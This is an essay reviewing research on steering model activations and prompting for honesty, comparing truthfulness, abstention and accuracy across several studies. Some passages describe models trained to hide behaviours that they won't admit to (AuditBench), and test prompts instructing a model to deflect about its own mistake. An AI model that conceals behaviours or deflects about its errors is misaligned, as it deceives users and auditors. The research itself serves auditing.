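Li, Patel and colleagues (2023), in *Inference-Time Intervention*, derived their steering directions without instructing the model to be honest. They recorded the output of every attention head at the end of each of 5,918 answers to TruthfulQA questions, labelled true or false. They then trained a probe on each head and kept the 48 heads with the most accurate probes, the best of which classified 83.3% of held-out answers correctly. For each of these heads, the steering direction points from the average output for false answers to the average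 for true ones. While the model answers, the method adds *ασθ* to the head's output, where *θ* is the direction, *σ* is the standard deviation of the outputs along it and *α* is the strength, usually 15 or 20.

The method therefore tests whether steering activations related to truth can change the answers, but not how asking the model to be honest affects them. Li and colleagues report truthfulness, and truthfulness multiplied by informativeness. The last column is calculated from these two figures.

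| Model | Truthful answers | Informative answers |
|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 31.6% → 49.1% | 97% → 89% |
| Alpaca | 32.7% → 66.6% | 99% → 98% |
| Vicuna | 55.6% → 88.6% | 93% → 84% |

More abstention can't explain all of these gains. With steering, at least 64% of Alpaca's answers must have been both true and informative, because 66.6% were true and only about 2% were uninformative. Without steering, the share was at most 32.7%. For Vicuna, it was at least 72% with steering and at most 56% without. Steering LLaMA-7B along random directions had almost no effect, so arbitrary disturbance of the activations doesn't explain the gains either.

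At higher strengths, however, the model replied "I have no comment" more often. As the strength increased, the product of the two scores rose and then fell. Li and colleagues suggest choosing the strength based on how much a user minds false answers, as one would choose a confidence threshold.

They also compared steering with a prompt containing worked examples. On LLaMA-7B, a base model, the examples raised truthfulness to 49.5%, about as much as steering did, and nearly all the answers were still informative. Using both raised truthfulness to 53.5%. However, worked examples are not an honesty instruction, and they may have taught the model the style of answer that scores well on the test.

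The steering directions may have captured that style too, since they came from other questions in the same test. Li and colleagues applied them unchanged to three other datasets, where accuracy rose far less than on TruthfulQA: from 46.6% to 51.3% on Natural Questions, from 89.6% to 91.1% on TriviaQA and from 35.7% to 40.2% on MMLU. The Natural Questions score is hard to interpret because the model chose between the true answer and one false one, so guessing would score about 50%.

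Newer methods can avoid much of the loss in informativeness. *Local Linearity of LLMs Enables Activation Steering via Model-Based Linear Optimal Control* (2026) presents a method that adjusts the steering as the activations change from layer to layer. On TruthfulQA, the method raised Llama-3-8B's product of truthfulness and informativeness by about 17%, and over 96% of answers were still informative.

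### Spreading the push across layers

Steering at a single layer makes the result depend heavily on which layer researchers choose. Góral, Winkels and Basart (2025), in *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models*, instead steered every layer, with strengths that follow a bell curve:

*α*_ℓ = exp(−(ℓ − *μ*)² / 2*σ*²)

Here ℓ is the layer number, *μ* is the layer with the strongest push and *σ* sets how widely the push spreads across layers. With *μ* = 16 and *σ* = 4, layer 16 gets the full push, layers 12 and 20 get 61% of it, and layers 8 and 24 get 14%. The vectors came from pairs of honest and dishonest prompts.

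The experiment covered seven Llama, Qwen and Mistral models with 1 to 14 billion weights, tested on MASK. In six of them, bell-curve steering gave higher honesty scores than either no steering or single-layer steering. It raised Llama-3.1-8B's score from 20.8% to 38.0%. In the seventh, Mistral-7B, it raised the score from 18.9% to 32.9%, but single-layer steering raised it to 40.7%.

Single-layer steering lowered the honesty scores of two Qwen models, from 27.0% to 24.4% for the 7B model and from 23.4% to 20.9% for the 14B model. Bell-curve steering instead raised the scores to 33.9% and 30.1%. The researchers picked the best layer and strength for each model using a quarter of MASK, so a setting that looked best on those questions could still lower honesty over the whole benchmark. They then scored all methods on the whole benchmark, including that quarter, which probably inflates the steered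 scores slightly.

Góral and colleagues report only honesty scores, so it isn't clear whether steering changed accuracy. Without steering, these four models scored below 37%, the lowest honesty score in the original MASK results, which suggests that Góral and colleagues don't count evasions as honest. If so, steering made the models state their beliefs more often, but some of those beliefs may have been false. The study also didn't compare steering with an honesty prompt.

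### Steering compared with an honest prompt

*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues, 2026) comes closest to comparing an honesty prompt with steering on the same questions. In each of 112 test scenarios, the system prompt tells the model about a mistake it made, such as missing a security flaw in a code review, and the affected user then asks about it. The honest and dishonest versions of the prompt differ only in their closing instruction, which tells the model either to report truthfully or to deflect.

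The experiments used three steering methods. One adds the same vector to every token's activations. The other two measure how far a token's activations lie along the honesty direction and change them only if that value is below a threshold. One of these moves the value to a fixed target. The other reflects it across the threshold, so a value of −3 becomes +3 when the strength is 1 and the threshold is 0. Another language model rated the honesty of the answers from 0 to 100.

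| Instruction and steering | Llama-3.3-70B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, no steering | 93 | 94 |
| Dishonest, no steering | 24 | 31 |
| Dishonest, same vector for every token | 75 | 80 |
| Dishonest, fixed target | 77 | 66 |
| Dishonest, reflection | 62 | 54 |

At best, steering closed a little over three quarters of the gap between the dishonest and honest prompts. The raters treated leaving out the mistake as dishonest, so evasion doesn't explain this gain. The prompt contained the facts, though, so the models needed to disclose them but not recall them.

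The comparison also gave the honest prompt an advantage, because it replaced the instruction to deflect, whereas steering was applied with that instruction still in place. Herbster and colleagues didn't compare steering with an honesty request added to a dishonest prompt, which would matter to a user who can't change the company's system prompt.

Much of the effect seems to come from weakening the instruction to deflect. The figures in the table are for steering the activations of both the prompt and the answer. When the researchers steered only the answer's tokens, the score for using the same vector on every token fell from 75 to 38 in Llama and from 80 to 45 in Qwen. This fits the idea that an honesty vector mostly reverses an instruction to lie.

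The same vectors made Llama-3.3-70B more honest on MASK but less accurate on MMLU.

| Steering of Llama-3.3-70B | MASK honesty | MMLU accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.6% | 82.2% |
| Same vector for every token | 77.1% | about 69% |
| Fixed target | 81.2% | 65.8% |
| Reflection | 75.5% | 78.9% |

Llama's activations on ordinary exam questions often fell below the honesty threshold, so the fixed-target method pushed them even though there was no lie to correct. The reflection method changes values near the threshold only slightly, and it achieved most of the gain in honesty while lowering accuracy by about three points.

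These results are much better than those of Wang and colleagues at Anthropic, who found that honesty prompts and fine-tuning both worked better than steering. Herbster and colleagues attribute the difference to better training examples for the vector and a more careful choice of layer. Their steering worked well on MASK, but they didn't test an honesty prompt there, so we don't know whether steering works better than prompting on that benchmark.

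Steering may have a larger advantage over asking when a model has been trained to conceal something. Herbster and colleagues used AuditBench, a set of models with hidden behaviours that they won't admit to when asked. An AI investigator uncovered the behaviour in 42–44% of cases without steering and in about 83–91% when it could also read steered answers. The benchmark's original honesty-steering tool had reached only 35–39%, so the results depend on the choice of vector and method.

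### Moving the willingness to answer

A vector can change accuracy on ordinary factual questions a great deal just by making the model answer more or less often. Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) showed this in *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, using a vector for confidence instead of honesty. They gave Gemma 3 27B 500 questions from SimpleQA, each with four possible answers and a fifth option to abstain. To build the vector, they took the model's activations on questions it had answered correctly with high confidence and subtracted its activations on questions it had answered correctly with low confidence. Because all these answers were right, the vector shouldn't reflect correctness.

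The table compares the strongest push in each direction. The correct and wrong shares of all questions follow from the published rates.

| Score | Towards low confidence | Towards high confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Abstained | 66.5% | 7.0% |
| Correct | 20% | 50% |
| Wrong | 14% | 43% |
| Accuracy when answering | 59.2% | 53.7% |

Accuracy over all questions rose by 30 points, although a slightly smaller share of the answers the model gave were right. About half of the extra answers were right, so the model had been withholding many right answers. Steering in the opposite direction makes the model look more careful, but removes more right answers than wrong ones.

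The model's confidence only weakly predicted whether its answer was correct (AUROC 0.62), and a probe on the activations just before the answer did no better (0.59). With a signal this weak, making the model more or less willing to answer will add or remove both right and wrong answers.

A prompt can also change how willing a model is to answer, though less predictably. Kumaran and colleagues told Gemma to abstain when its confidence was below a stated threshold. With the first wording, the model abstained on fewer than 5% of questions at every threshold below 80%. They then tried 20 paraphrases and chose one that made it abstain on every question at a threshold of 100%.

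Itai, Hirako and Yamagiwa (2026), in *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models*, built vectors for abstention. They built one from pairs of questions, such as "Who wrote the novel *Pride and Prejudice*?" and the same question about an invented novel. Adding it at some middle layers of Qwen3-4B made the model abstain more often on questions about the invented novels and other fictional things, but also on questions about real ones. Itai and colleagues didn't check whether the remaining answers were correct. They also built vectors from ambiguous questions and harmful requests, and each vector affected the other kinds of abstention too. Someone who uses such a vector to stop a model from abstaining too often should therefore check that the model still refuses harmful requests.

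None of these experiments compares an honesty prompt with an honesty vector on the same ordinary questions while counting abstentions separately. The TruthfulQA results show that steering can produce new correct answers where a model tends to repeat misconceptions, and the AuditBench results suggest something similar for concealed behaviour. The confidence experiment suggests that, for obscure facts a model barely knows, steering mainly changes how readily the model answers.

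### The commit-abstain circuit

Nguyen, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *The Commit-Abstain Circuit*, looked for the parts of a model that decide whether it answers. They studied ten models with 3 to 14 billion weights, using answerable and unanswerable questions from three datasets. They measured each model's preference just before the first word of its reply:

Δ = (score of the likeliest token that begins an answer) − (score of the likeliest token that begins an abstention)

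A positive margin means that the model's most probable answer token is more probable than its most probable abstention token. On one unanswerable question, Qwen 3.5 4B had a margin of +3.25, so its top answer token was e^3.25, or about 26, times as probable as its top abstention token, and it answered. The sign of the margin correctly predicted whether the models would answer or abstain in 97.6% of cases.

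To find the responsible components, the researchers put a gate on every attention head and every MLP sublayer (the other main component of a layer) that could reduce the component's output by any amount, down to zero. They trained the gates to raise the margin on answerable questions and lower it on unanswerable ones, once with a pressure to open every gate and once with a pressure to close every gate. Components whose gates stayed open despite the pressure to close promote answering, and those whose gates stayed closed despite the pressure to open promote abstention. Together they make up the circuit, typically about 5% of all components. The components that promote answering generally come in earlier layers, and those that promote abstention come later and are often too weak to prevent an answer.

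The researchers then tested these roles by strengthening or removing the components. In the table, a needless abstention means declining to answer an answerable question, and the last column is calculated as if there were equal numbers of answerable and unanswerable questions.

| Change to the circuit | Needless abstentions | Unanswerable questions answered | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 32.0% | 29.6% | 69.2% |
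| Stronger answering components | 21.0% | 41.8% | 68.6% |
| Stronger abstention components | 41.5% | 19.7% | 69.4% |

Strengthening either group replaced one kind of mistake with the other and left the share of correct decisions almost unchanged. The confidence vector had a very similar effect on Gemma.

As expected, removing the components that promote abstention turned more abstentions into answers than answers into abstentions. But removing the components that promote answering had the same effect, changing 31.7% of decisions from abstaining to answering and only 3.4% the other way. Removing them also made the margin much worse at separating answerable from unanswerable questions. These components evidently help to tell the two apart, so "answering components" is too simple a description.

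The circuit contains more information than the models use. Nguyen and colleagues trained a small classifier on its activations to decide when a model should abstain. The classifier was right 81.4% of the time, 12.2 percentage points more than the margin alone, and reduced needless abstentions from 32.0% to 12.7%. On two datasets it hadn't trained on, it gained 6.9 points on average. A more selective intervention could therefore do better than one applied uniformly, although this classifier needed labelled examples of when to abstain.

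These tests cover only whether a model tries to answer questions that have no answer or lack necessary information. People usually want an honesty instruction to prevent wrong answers to answerable questions, which the tests don't cover. Nguyen and colleagues also didn't test an honesty instruction, so it isn't known whether telling a model to "say so if you don't know" works by strengthening the later components.

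### Side effects and transfer

Strong steering can damage the text before it changes what the model claims. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) steered seven models after training them on wrong answers. Sample answers were coherent without steering, but when the added vector was as large as the model's typical activations, they often consisted of one word or short string repeated dozens of times. The study scored errors by how closely a text resembled known right and wrong answers, and it warns that this score means little for such output. In Qwen3-4B, abstention vectors often had the same effect when added in early layers. Damage can also build up slowly. In Herbster and colleagues' longer conversations, adding the same vector to every token made the model repeat its earlier sentences more often.

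Steering can change a model's answers without making them more accurate. In *How Context Shapes Truth* (2026), steering along a truth direction switched models' "True" and "False" answers in almost all cases, except in Qwen. If a model were right 90% of the time, switching every answer would make it right only 10% of the time.

Each new model needs its own search for a layer and steering strength, because settings that work for one model may fail for another. Mistral and Qwen generally needed stronger steering than Llama in that study, and Herbster and colleagues got their best results at layer 26 of 80 in Llama but at layer 32 of 64 in Qwen.

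## Training studies and honesty instructions in deployed systems

Unlike activation steering, an instruction can be added without access to a model's internals. In August 2024, a Reddit user looking through the files of a test version of macOS found what appeared to be the prompts behind Apple's new AI features. Willison (2024), in *macOS 15.1 Beta 1*, quoted a prompt for drafting email replies of up to 50 words, which ended with "Do not hallucinate. Do not make up factual information."

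Some people doubted that this could work. Quartz's *Apple's AI is a far cry from Tim Cook's goal* called such prompts a thin line of defence and described a test of another prompt, which told a photo tool not to write sad stories. The tool refused to show "images of sadness" but produced "a video of people in mourning". *AI*, a report on the German news site heise, described a related worry about Apple's request for answers in JSON, a strict data format. Software can check whether an answer is valid JSON and try again if it isn't, but it has no equally simple check for an invented fact.

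The email task is easier than answering questions from memory because the prompt supplies the message, a draft reply and the details to add. To follow the instruction, the model mostly has to keep to that text. The "Don't Make It Up" instruction in the Balzac test required something similar, and it clearly reduced invention in two of four models.

### Goldberg's two conditions

In *Is telling a model to "not hallucinate" absurd?*, the computer scientist Yoav Goldberg (2024) wrote that he saw no reason why the instruction shouldn't work, though it had first struck him as silly. In his view, something inside the model must differ between recalling an answer and improvising one, in a way that can influence what it writes. The model must also connect the words "don't hallucinate" with that difference. If the difference exists, developers can teach the connection by training the model on contrasting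 examples. Goldberg guessed that they had probably already done so for strong commercial models.

For the first condition, he cited research in which probes detected false statements and unanswerable questions from activations. The commit-abstain experiments showed that models contain more of this information than they use. But the signal can be weak for obscure facts, as it was for Gemma on SimpleQA. Geva Pipek (2026), in *Position*, argues that most progress on factual questions has come from storing more facts, not from models getting better at distinguishing questions they can answer correctly from those they can't, and conjectures that this distinction is inherently difficult to make. If so, even a model trained to obey the instruction perfectly would have to withhold many right answers to avoid giving wrong ones.

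Goldberg also suggested how the instruction could make more answers correct. Suppose a model gives the right date a probability of 60% and spreads the rest over wrong dates. If the software picks at random according to these probabilities, the model answers correctly six times in ten. If training had taught the model to concentrate its probability on the most likely answer when told not to hallucinate, it would be right almost every time. But if the most likely answer is wrong, as with a popular mistake, the model would lose its occasional correct answers.

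### An early comparison of prompting and fine-tuning

Yang and colleagues compared the two approaches in *Alignment for Honesty*, using TriviaQA questions and the 13-billion-parameter chat version of Llama 2. In one condition, they only told the model that it could say it was unable to answer. In others, they fine-tuned it on examples of answering questions it tended to get right and declining those it tended to get wrong. The table uses their scores from the 100-question example. Prudence is the share of unknown questions the model declines, and over-conservativeness is the share of known questions it declines.

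| Method | Prudence | Over-conservativeness | Honesty score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No instruction | 0% | 0% | 50.0% |
| Instruction only | 33.8% | 12.5% | 60.6% |
| Simplest fine-tuning | 47.7% | 9.9% | 68.9% |
| Best-scoring fine-tuning | 67.7% | 15.9% | 75.9% |

The instruction had an effect, and a selective one, since the model declined unknown questions almost three times as often as known ones. Even the simplest fine-tuning did better on both counts. This fits Goldberg's argument well, since the model could already tell the two kinds of question apart to some extent, and training taught it to act on the difference.

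### Refusals that disappeared with the instruction

A more recent experiment tested the effect of removing the honesty instruction. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, trained two small models, MiMo-7B and Qwen3-4B, by rewarding their answers. For short questions, a correct answer earned 1 point, a refusal such as "I don't know" earned 0.1, a wrong answer earned nothing, and an answer in an unreadable format lost 0.2. The reward for caution was very mild, since answering scored higher on average than refusing whenever the chance of being right exceeded 10%.

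In the main version of the training, Qwen's wrong answers on TriviaQA fell from 65.9% to 28.9% of all questions, while its correct answers rose from 33.7% to 45.4%. The rise in accuracy may come partly from practice, since the training data included other TriviaQA questions and rewarded only exact matches with the listed answer. On the harder SimpleQA, wrong answers fell from 70.6% to 13.0%, and correct answers also fell slightly, from 2.7% to 1.8%. MiMo's wrong answers dropped sharply in the first 40 training steps, and its accuracy rose substantially only after that.

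The models also learned to make fewer claims in long answers. On LongFact, a test of long factual answers, Qwen's average number of claims fell from 22.6 to 14.7, while the share that were correct rose from 89.9% to 97.3%. Each answer therefore contained about 14 correct claims instead of 20, but far fewer false ones.

In a separate run by Wang and colleagues, half of the training prompts included an explicit instruction to say "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When they tested the model without the instruction, its accuracy on unanswerable questions, where the correct response is to decline, was zero.

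Training did not teach the model a general habit of recognizing and declining unanswerable questions, because the model showed no such habit without the one-sentence instruction. Wang and colleagues conclude that the ability to refuse was tightly bound to the instruction, meaning that including the instruction turned refusal on. Supporting that conclusion requires a score for the same model with the instruction in place, which they don't report. Their main models declined 74–97% of unanswerable questions after training, so it's reasonable to think that this one also declined many when told to, but the experiment would be much stronger with that score.

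It's odd that the model learned nothing from the half of the prompts without the instruction. The reason may be that this kind of training can only reinforce what a model tries. If the model never said "I don't know" without being told to, it never earned the reward for it. Developers could check this by adding examples of "I don't know" answers to prompts without the instruction before the reward training starts.

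Training can also leave a model's behaviour depending too little on the wording of the prompt. In the Reinforced Hesitation experiment, the penalty stated in the prompt had only a small effect on how often the model abstained.

### What the model connects the words with

Developers can build the connection deliberately. *Balancing Truthfulness and Informativeness with Uncertainty-Aware Instruction Fine-Tuning* (2025) used some training examples with a system prompt that asked the model to answer and then list the claims it was unsure of, and others with a prompt that asked only for a direct answer. Goldberg had such contrasting examples in mind. A user of the trained model could choose between the two behaviours by changing the prompt.

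The model may instead learn to react to the question's format. *LLM Abstention Can Be a Prompt Artifact, in Addition to Genuine Uncertainty* (2025) examined multiple-choice questions with an "Unknown" option and found that training models to follow instructions made them choose it more often, even on questions they could answer. When an irrelevant word such as "Cerulean" replaced "Unknown", the models picked it about as often, within 6.2 percentage points. With the extra option removed, they answered 52.5–83.4% of these questions correctly. The lower figure would be no better than guessing if only two options remained, but the upper one suggests some models had withheld many right answers. Choosing "Cerulean" can't be an admission of ignorance, so researchers who count "Unknown" answers as honesty may be counting a reaction to the format.

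An unrelated instruction is a good control for the effect of adding any extra sentence to a prompt. *When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (2026) gave models questions that the accompanying image couldn't answer. Instructions to refuse in such cases had much larger effects than an unrelated safety instruction on the same images and questions, so the content of the instructions mattered. But moving the instruction to a different place in the prompt reversed its effect in some models. Further training brought refusals close to 100%, though some responses also attempted an answer, which a grader looking only for a refusal would have missed.

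*AbstentionOPSD* (2026) tries to make the instruction unnecessary. It first shows that a two-sentence instruction to abstain if the information given isn't enough markedly changed how reasoning models handled questions with a missing premise. Because the instruction contains no facts about the question, the paper infers that the model already represents whether the premises are sufficient, but that its usual way of answering suppresses this information. It then trains the model to behave without the instruction as it does with it, using a single unlabelled example. The inference only holds if the instruction makes the model abstain more on unanswerable questions than on answerable ones. If the instruction just made the model more reluctant to answer anything, its behaviour would also change, and training would make that reluctance permanent.

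### Training models to abstain by default

In *HypoTermInstruct*, Uluoglakci and Taskaya Temizel tested whether abstention learned on one kind of question carries over to others, using 400 training runs on two small models. They wrote questions about terms that don't exist and trained the models to acknowledge uncertainty about them. Each run had a matched control in which ordinary training examples replaced these questions. The median gain on a test with invented terms ranged from 1.36% to 26.46%. On FactScore, which checks individual claims in longer texts, it was only 0.52–0.61%, and scores on the MMLU knowledge test fell by about 0.3%. The matched controls make these small differences more credible than they would be in a single run. The results suggest that a model can learn to be careful about invented terms without becoming much more careful about real facts.

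*From Reweighting to Rewriting* (2026) cites earlier work with similar results, in which abstention training carried over poorly to new subjects and models, and later fine-tuning could weaken it. But training can have broader effects, as when Anthropic's general honesty examples reduced unrelated lies.

The models in *Jais 3* (November 2026) are the clearest recent example of models that often abstain across several tests. With high-effort thinking, the six models abstained on 80–94% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions they didn't answer correctly, and on 68–84% in an Arabic version. The medians for other open models were 4% on the English version and 5% on the Arabic one. The table gives the results for 1,000 questions in English, calculated from the published abstention rates and F-scores (the F-score combines accuracy on all questions with accuracy on the questions answered).

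| Model | Correct | Wrong | Abstained | Accuracy when answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jais-3-375B | 30 | 63 | 907 | 32% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 256 | 272 | 472 | 48% |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 548 | 439 | 13 | 56% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 722 | 276 | 2 | 72% |

The largest Jais model gave far fewer wrong answers than the others, but it answered very few questions, and two thirds of its answers were wrong. If a correct answer earns one point and a wrong answer loses *L* points, Jais scores 30 − 63*L* and GPT-5.6 Sol scores 722 − 276*L*. Jais scores higher only when *L* is above about 3.2, and a model that never answered would then beat both.

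This comparison is a little unfair to Jais because the test allows no tools. Jais's developers built it to work with search, where detecting that it lacks an answer can lead it to look one up. They trained it partly on examples of an agent searching Wikipedia for answers to questions the model had previously got wrong. They didn't isolate which part of the training caused the abstentions, so other developers don't know which step to copy.

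Abstention also depends on the thinking-effort setting. At low effort, all six models abstained on fewer than 3% of the SimpleQA-Verified questions they did not answer correctly. Their F-scores rose because they answered far more often, which suggests that some of the answers withheld at high effort would have been right. Users who switch to low effort to save money would lose nearly all of the models' caution on such questions.

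On AA-Omniscience, however, the low-effort models still abstained on 22–62% of the questions they didn't answer correctly, possibly because that test normally includes an instruction to answer only if confident. Some other models, run at high effort, changed even more between the two tests. Gemini 3.8 Flash's rate rose from 0% on SimpleQA-Verified to 54% on AA-Omniscience, and Nemotron 3 Ultra's from 3% to 83%, but GPT-5.6 Sol's rose only from 1% to 6%. The tests also use different questions, so these figures can't show how much the instruction contributed.

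### Honesty prompts in Apertus

Apertus, a family of open models from Swiss universities, has honesty prompts in its training process and its recommended system prompt. Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues (*Apertus*, 2025) collected training answers from five other models, including versions of Llama and Qwen. Each model answered about 380,000 questions twice, once with its default system prompt and once with a prompt that asked it to be truthful, helpful or honest. A separate model scored the answers, and the developers used the scores to train Apertus towards the higher-scoring ones.

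The honesty prompts were therefore used to get varied answers from other models, not to teach Apertus to follow such prompts. Training of this kind wouldn't necessarily teach a model to connect an instruction to be honest with honest behaviour. Hernández-Cano and colleagues don't compare the accuracy of answers produced with and without the prompts in their account of this step. They mention preliminary experiments in which the quality of the training answers, within a reasonable range, made little difference to the finished model.

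The prompts also show that developers use these terms loosely. The "helpful" prompts mostly ask the model to admit uncertainty, and one asks it to use words such as "I guess" and "perhaps". The "honest" prompts ask for factual accuracy, and the "truthful" prompts ask for content that is accurate but also positive and engaging. The headings were probably mixed up. This wouldn't have affected the training much, because each type was equally likely to be used, but anyone copying the prompts to get more admissions of ignorance would need the "helpful" list rather than the "honest" one.

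### Recommendations and measured effects

The recommended system prompt for Apertus instructs the model to put factual correctness first and to state "unknown" rather than guess when evidence is insufficient. This is one of about 50 instructions in the prompt. Another is to cite sources for factual claims, which might lead a model without a search tool to invent citations.

Much of the Apertus prompt summarizes a charter of principles that the developers tested in a survey of Swiss residents. In the survey, 87% of respondents said that a chatbot should always follow the article on knowledge and reasoning, which includes the rule about not guessing. This is good evidence that people want a model to admit ignorance, but it doesn't show that the instruction makes Apertus do so. The developers warn that the models may still hallucinate.

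Wang and colleagues recommend putting an explicit instruction such as "If the answer is unknown, state that you do not know" in the system prompt. They base this advice on an experiment, but it applies best to models trained with the same kind of instruction. With a similar instruction, a Llama model without that training almost stopped answering PopQA questions. Official advice can also go beyond the evidence, as when developer guides recommend assigning the model a role.

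Developers' experience is harder to interpret. A programmer who replied to Goldberg reported using the instruction "with much success", especially with larger models. The programmer also supplies reference text, has the model review its own output and lets it reject bad input. Any of these could have reduced errors even without the instruction.

Apple's prompt raises the same difficulty. People can see what the email feature writes with the line, but not what it would have written without it. Testing a copy of the prompt without the line on a different model wouldn't show the line's effect on Apple's model. As Willison notes, Apple may have used an adapter, a small set of extra weights tuned to work with a specific prompt. A model tuned this way might depend on the line, as the one trained by Wang and colleagues did, even if another model ignored it.

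A company can run the missing comparison by randomly omitting the honesty instruction from some conversations while keeping the model, the other instructions and the time period the same. It would also need a third group of conversations with an irrelevant line of similar length, and it would need to count correct answers, wrong answers and abstentions separately.

Detecting a small effect requires a lot of data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the rate of wrong answers from 10% to 5%, at the usual 5% significance level, the company needs about 430 graded answers per group. For a fall from 10% to 9%, it needs about 13,500 per group.
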